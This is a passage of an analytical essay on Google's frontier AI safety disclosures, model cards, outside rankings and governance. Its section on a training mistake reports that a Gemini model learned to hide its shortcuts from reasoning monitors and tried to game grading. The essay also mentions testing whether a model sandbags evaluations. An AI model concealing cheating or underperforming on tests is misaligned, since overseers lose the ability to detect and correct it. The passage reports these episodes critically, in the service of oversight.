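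### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google does not promise in the framework to publish its test results. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, the company "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities.

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which also called for companies to be open with the public about how they handle severe risks.

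In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, though it described the model as its most capable yet. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke both promises. Google published a card about three weeks after the release, but it was only six pages long, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager".

Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the next detailed report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. Google was treating the version it had released as a preview, but this makes little difference to safety, because people can misuse a preview too. Bankston also worried that Google might not publish separate results for specialised versions, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the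 original.

In August, a group of British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They complained that the card contained no real detail about outside testing and that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had taken part. Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was keeping its commitments. It said the institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

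That answered the question about the institute, but people had been using the model for weeks before they could read Google's safety report. The promises set no deadline in days, so Google could argue that it had kept them in the end. The lawmakers had the better argument, because a safety report is most useful to people who are deciding whether to use a model or object to its release. There is no evidence that Google skipped the tests themselves.

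Other companies disclosed no more than Google that spring. Meta's Llama 4 model card was about as short as Google's, and OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

### What Google published with Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google had the Gemini 3 Pro model card ready when it launched the model on 18 November 2025, judging by the dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google said the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. The same month, it published the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate account of the model's results under that framework.

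Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new AI models at length, objected that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested Gemini 3. Named testers could confirm that Google had described their findings fairly, but as it is, readers have to trust Google's account of the outside tests as well as of its own.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. It announced the model on 30 September 2026 and gave selected cyber defenders early access without the usual guardrails (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said the model had already found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Everyone else got access on 13 October, the same day Google published its safety post.

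Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card. Google discusses outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation in separate sections. Its assessment of whether Argon had reached the loss-of-control thresholds has no such section, though outsiders may have examined that danger elsewhere. Google also considers whether the model might recognise a weapons test and deliberately do badly, which would make it look safer than it is.

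Google also concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu named self-improvement as a major reason for Google's rapid releases. Both statements can be true, because a company can release models faster without AI progress as a whole speeding up much. But if Google decided that its models had substantially accelerated AI progress, it would have to write a safety case, and its framework would recommend much stronger security. Google is judging its own research speed, largely from information that outsiders don't have, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that its models are not close to the threshold.

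### The training mistake

Along with Argon, Google published an account of a mistake it had made in training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, that is, appearing to finish a task without properly doing it. Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too.

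The model then discussed its shortcuts openly 61% less often, which could have looked like an improvement to someone who read only its reasoning. But Google had in effect trained the model not to mention its cheating, since it still took shortcuts and the share it left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The mistake was serious because Google's safety researchers rely partly on models' written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. A model that hides small shortcuts isn't necessarily scheming, but the same mistake in a more capable model could prevent monitors from detecting something worse. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

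Google was candid in publishing the figures. It could easily have kept the failure to itself, and other developers can now check whether they have made the same mistake. But the disclosure did Google fairly little harm, since it supported a policy the company already had. It is evidence that Google's researchers look for such problems, but weaker evidence that the company would disclose one that threatened a launch.

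Dragan and Popa also reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. In rare cases during training, it tried to game its grading.

### How Google compares with its rivals

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read public documents and the companies' survey answers, then graded each company in each area. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A as 4.0 points and an F as 0. The table leaves out two of the areas, current harms and information sharing.

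| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
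| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Google's overall grade didn't change from the previous edition, while OpenAI's fell from C+ to C. The reviewers praised Google for adding manipulation, misalignment and internal use to its framework, but said it was "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership". They also wanted an executive in charge of risk and an independent audit.

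The grades measure what experts can learn about a company's practices, so they reward disclosure as well as safety. The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, which makes small gaps like the one between Google and OpenAI unreliable. They also used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, four months before Google published its long report on Argon.

Max Tegmark's institute campaigns, which might make its grades harsh, but that doesn't explain how it ranked the companies. Elon Musk's company got an F even though Musk took humanity's side against Page.

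### Hassabis's plan and the Paris Call

The same month, Demis Hassabis proposed his industry body, which would test every company's frontier models and coordinate a slowdown if the dangers grew. By then he, Anthropic and OpenAI had all said they would support a pause in some circumstances.

The institute was unimpressed by such offers because they applied only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. Nobody had volunteered to go first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it and who would judge. The institute also urged Google DeepMind to align its public policy positions with its leaders' statements about safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the index as a sign that voluntary safety measures were eroding before governments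 had found a durable replacement.

Hassabis's plan partly answers the criticism, because its mostly independent board could do the judging. The plan doesn't solve the problem of China, because an American-led body could keep an unsafe model off the US market but couldn't stop a Chinese company from training one.

Even if Google won't pause alone, it could carry out parts of the plan by itself. It could give outside testers every frontier model 30 days before release, name the testers, and publish their findings at launch, though this would cause some delay.

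Google also did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a much weaker agreement that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Meta, the United States and China did not sign either.

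Google's reasons for refusing to sign are unclear. It may have preferred an American-led arrangement like the one Hassabis had proposed, or wanted to avoid another promise that critics could accuse it of breaking. The agreement required so little that either signing or refusing would be weak evidence of how much Google cares about safety.

### Would a company with other leaders have done the same?

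Neither Page nor Brin is known to have had a part in the framework, the model cards or the decision on the Paris Call. Brin complained about "nanny products" a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, but his complaint was not about safety reports.

Competition is enough to explain why the Gemini 2.5 Pro card was late. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, and it could release the model sooner by leaving the paperwork until after the launch. The later improvement doesn't prove that Google's leaders had become more worried about AI, either. The institute noted that five companies, including Google, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at least twelve developers had a published safety policy by the time of version 3.0, so having one hardly distinguishes Google.

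Leaders' opinions about humanity don't seem to determine how carefully companies test their models. If they did, xAI should do better than Google, but it scored 0.65 to Google's 2.01, and the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Anthropic, whose founders are safety-minded, did score highest. But OpenAI, whose leaders are not known for views like Page's, scored only slightly higher than Google.

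Google's rules themselves also fit poorly with successionism. A company whose leaders were content for AI to replace humanity would have little reason of its own to set a threshold for models that undermine human control, or to report that it had accidentally trained one to hide its cheating. A profit-seeking company would have some reason to do both, just as it would have some reason to fund safety research.

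Google compares worst with its two closest rivals on governance, where it got a C-, OpenAI got a C and Anthropic got a B. OpenAI at least has a named Safety Advisory Group, although OpenAI's leaders can overrule it. Google is reluctant to say who can stop a launch. One would expect that from a successionist founder, but also from Sundar Pichai, who refused DeepMind its 3-3-3 board for commercial reasons.
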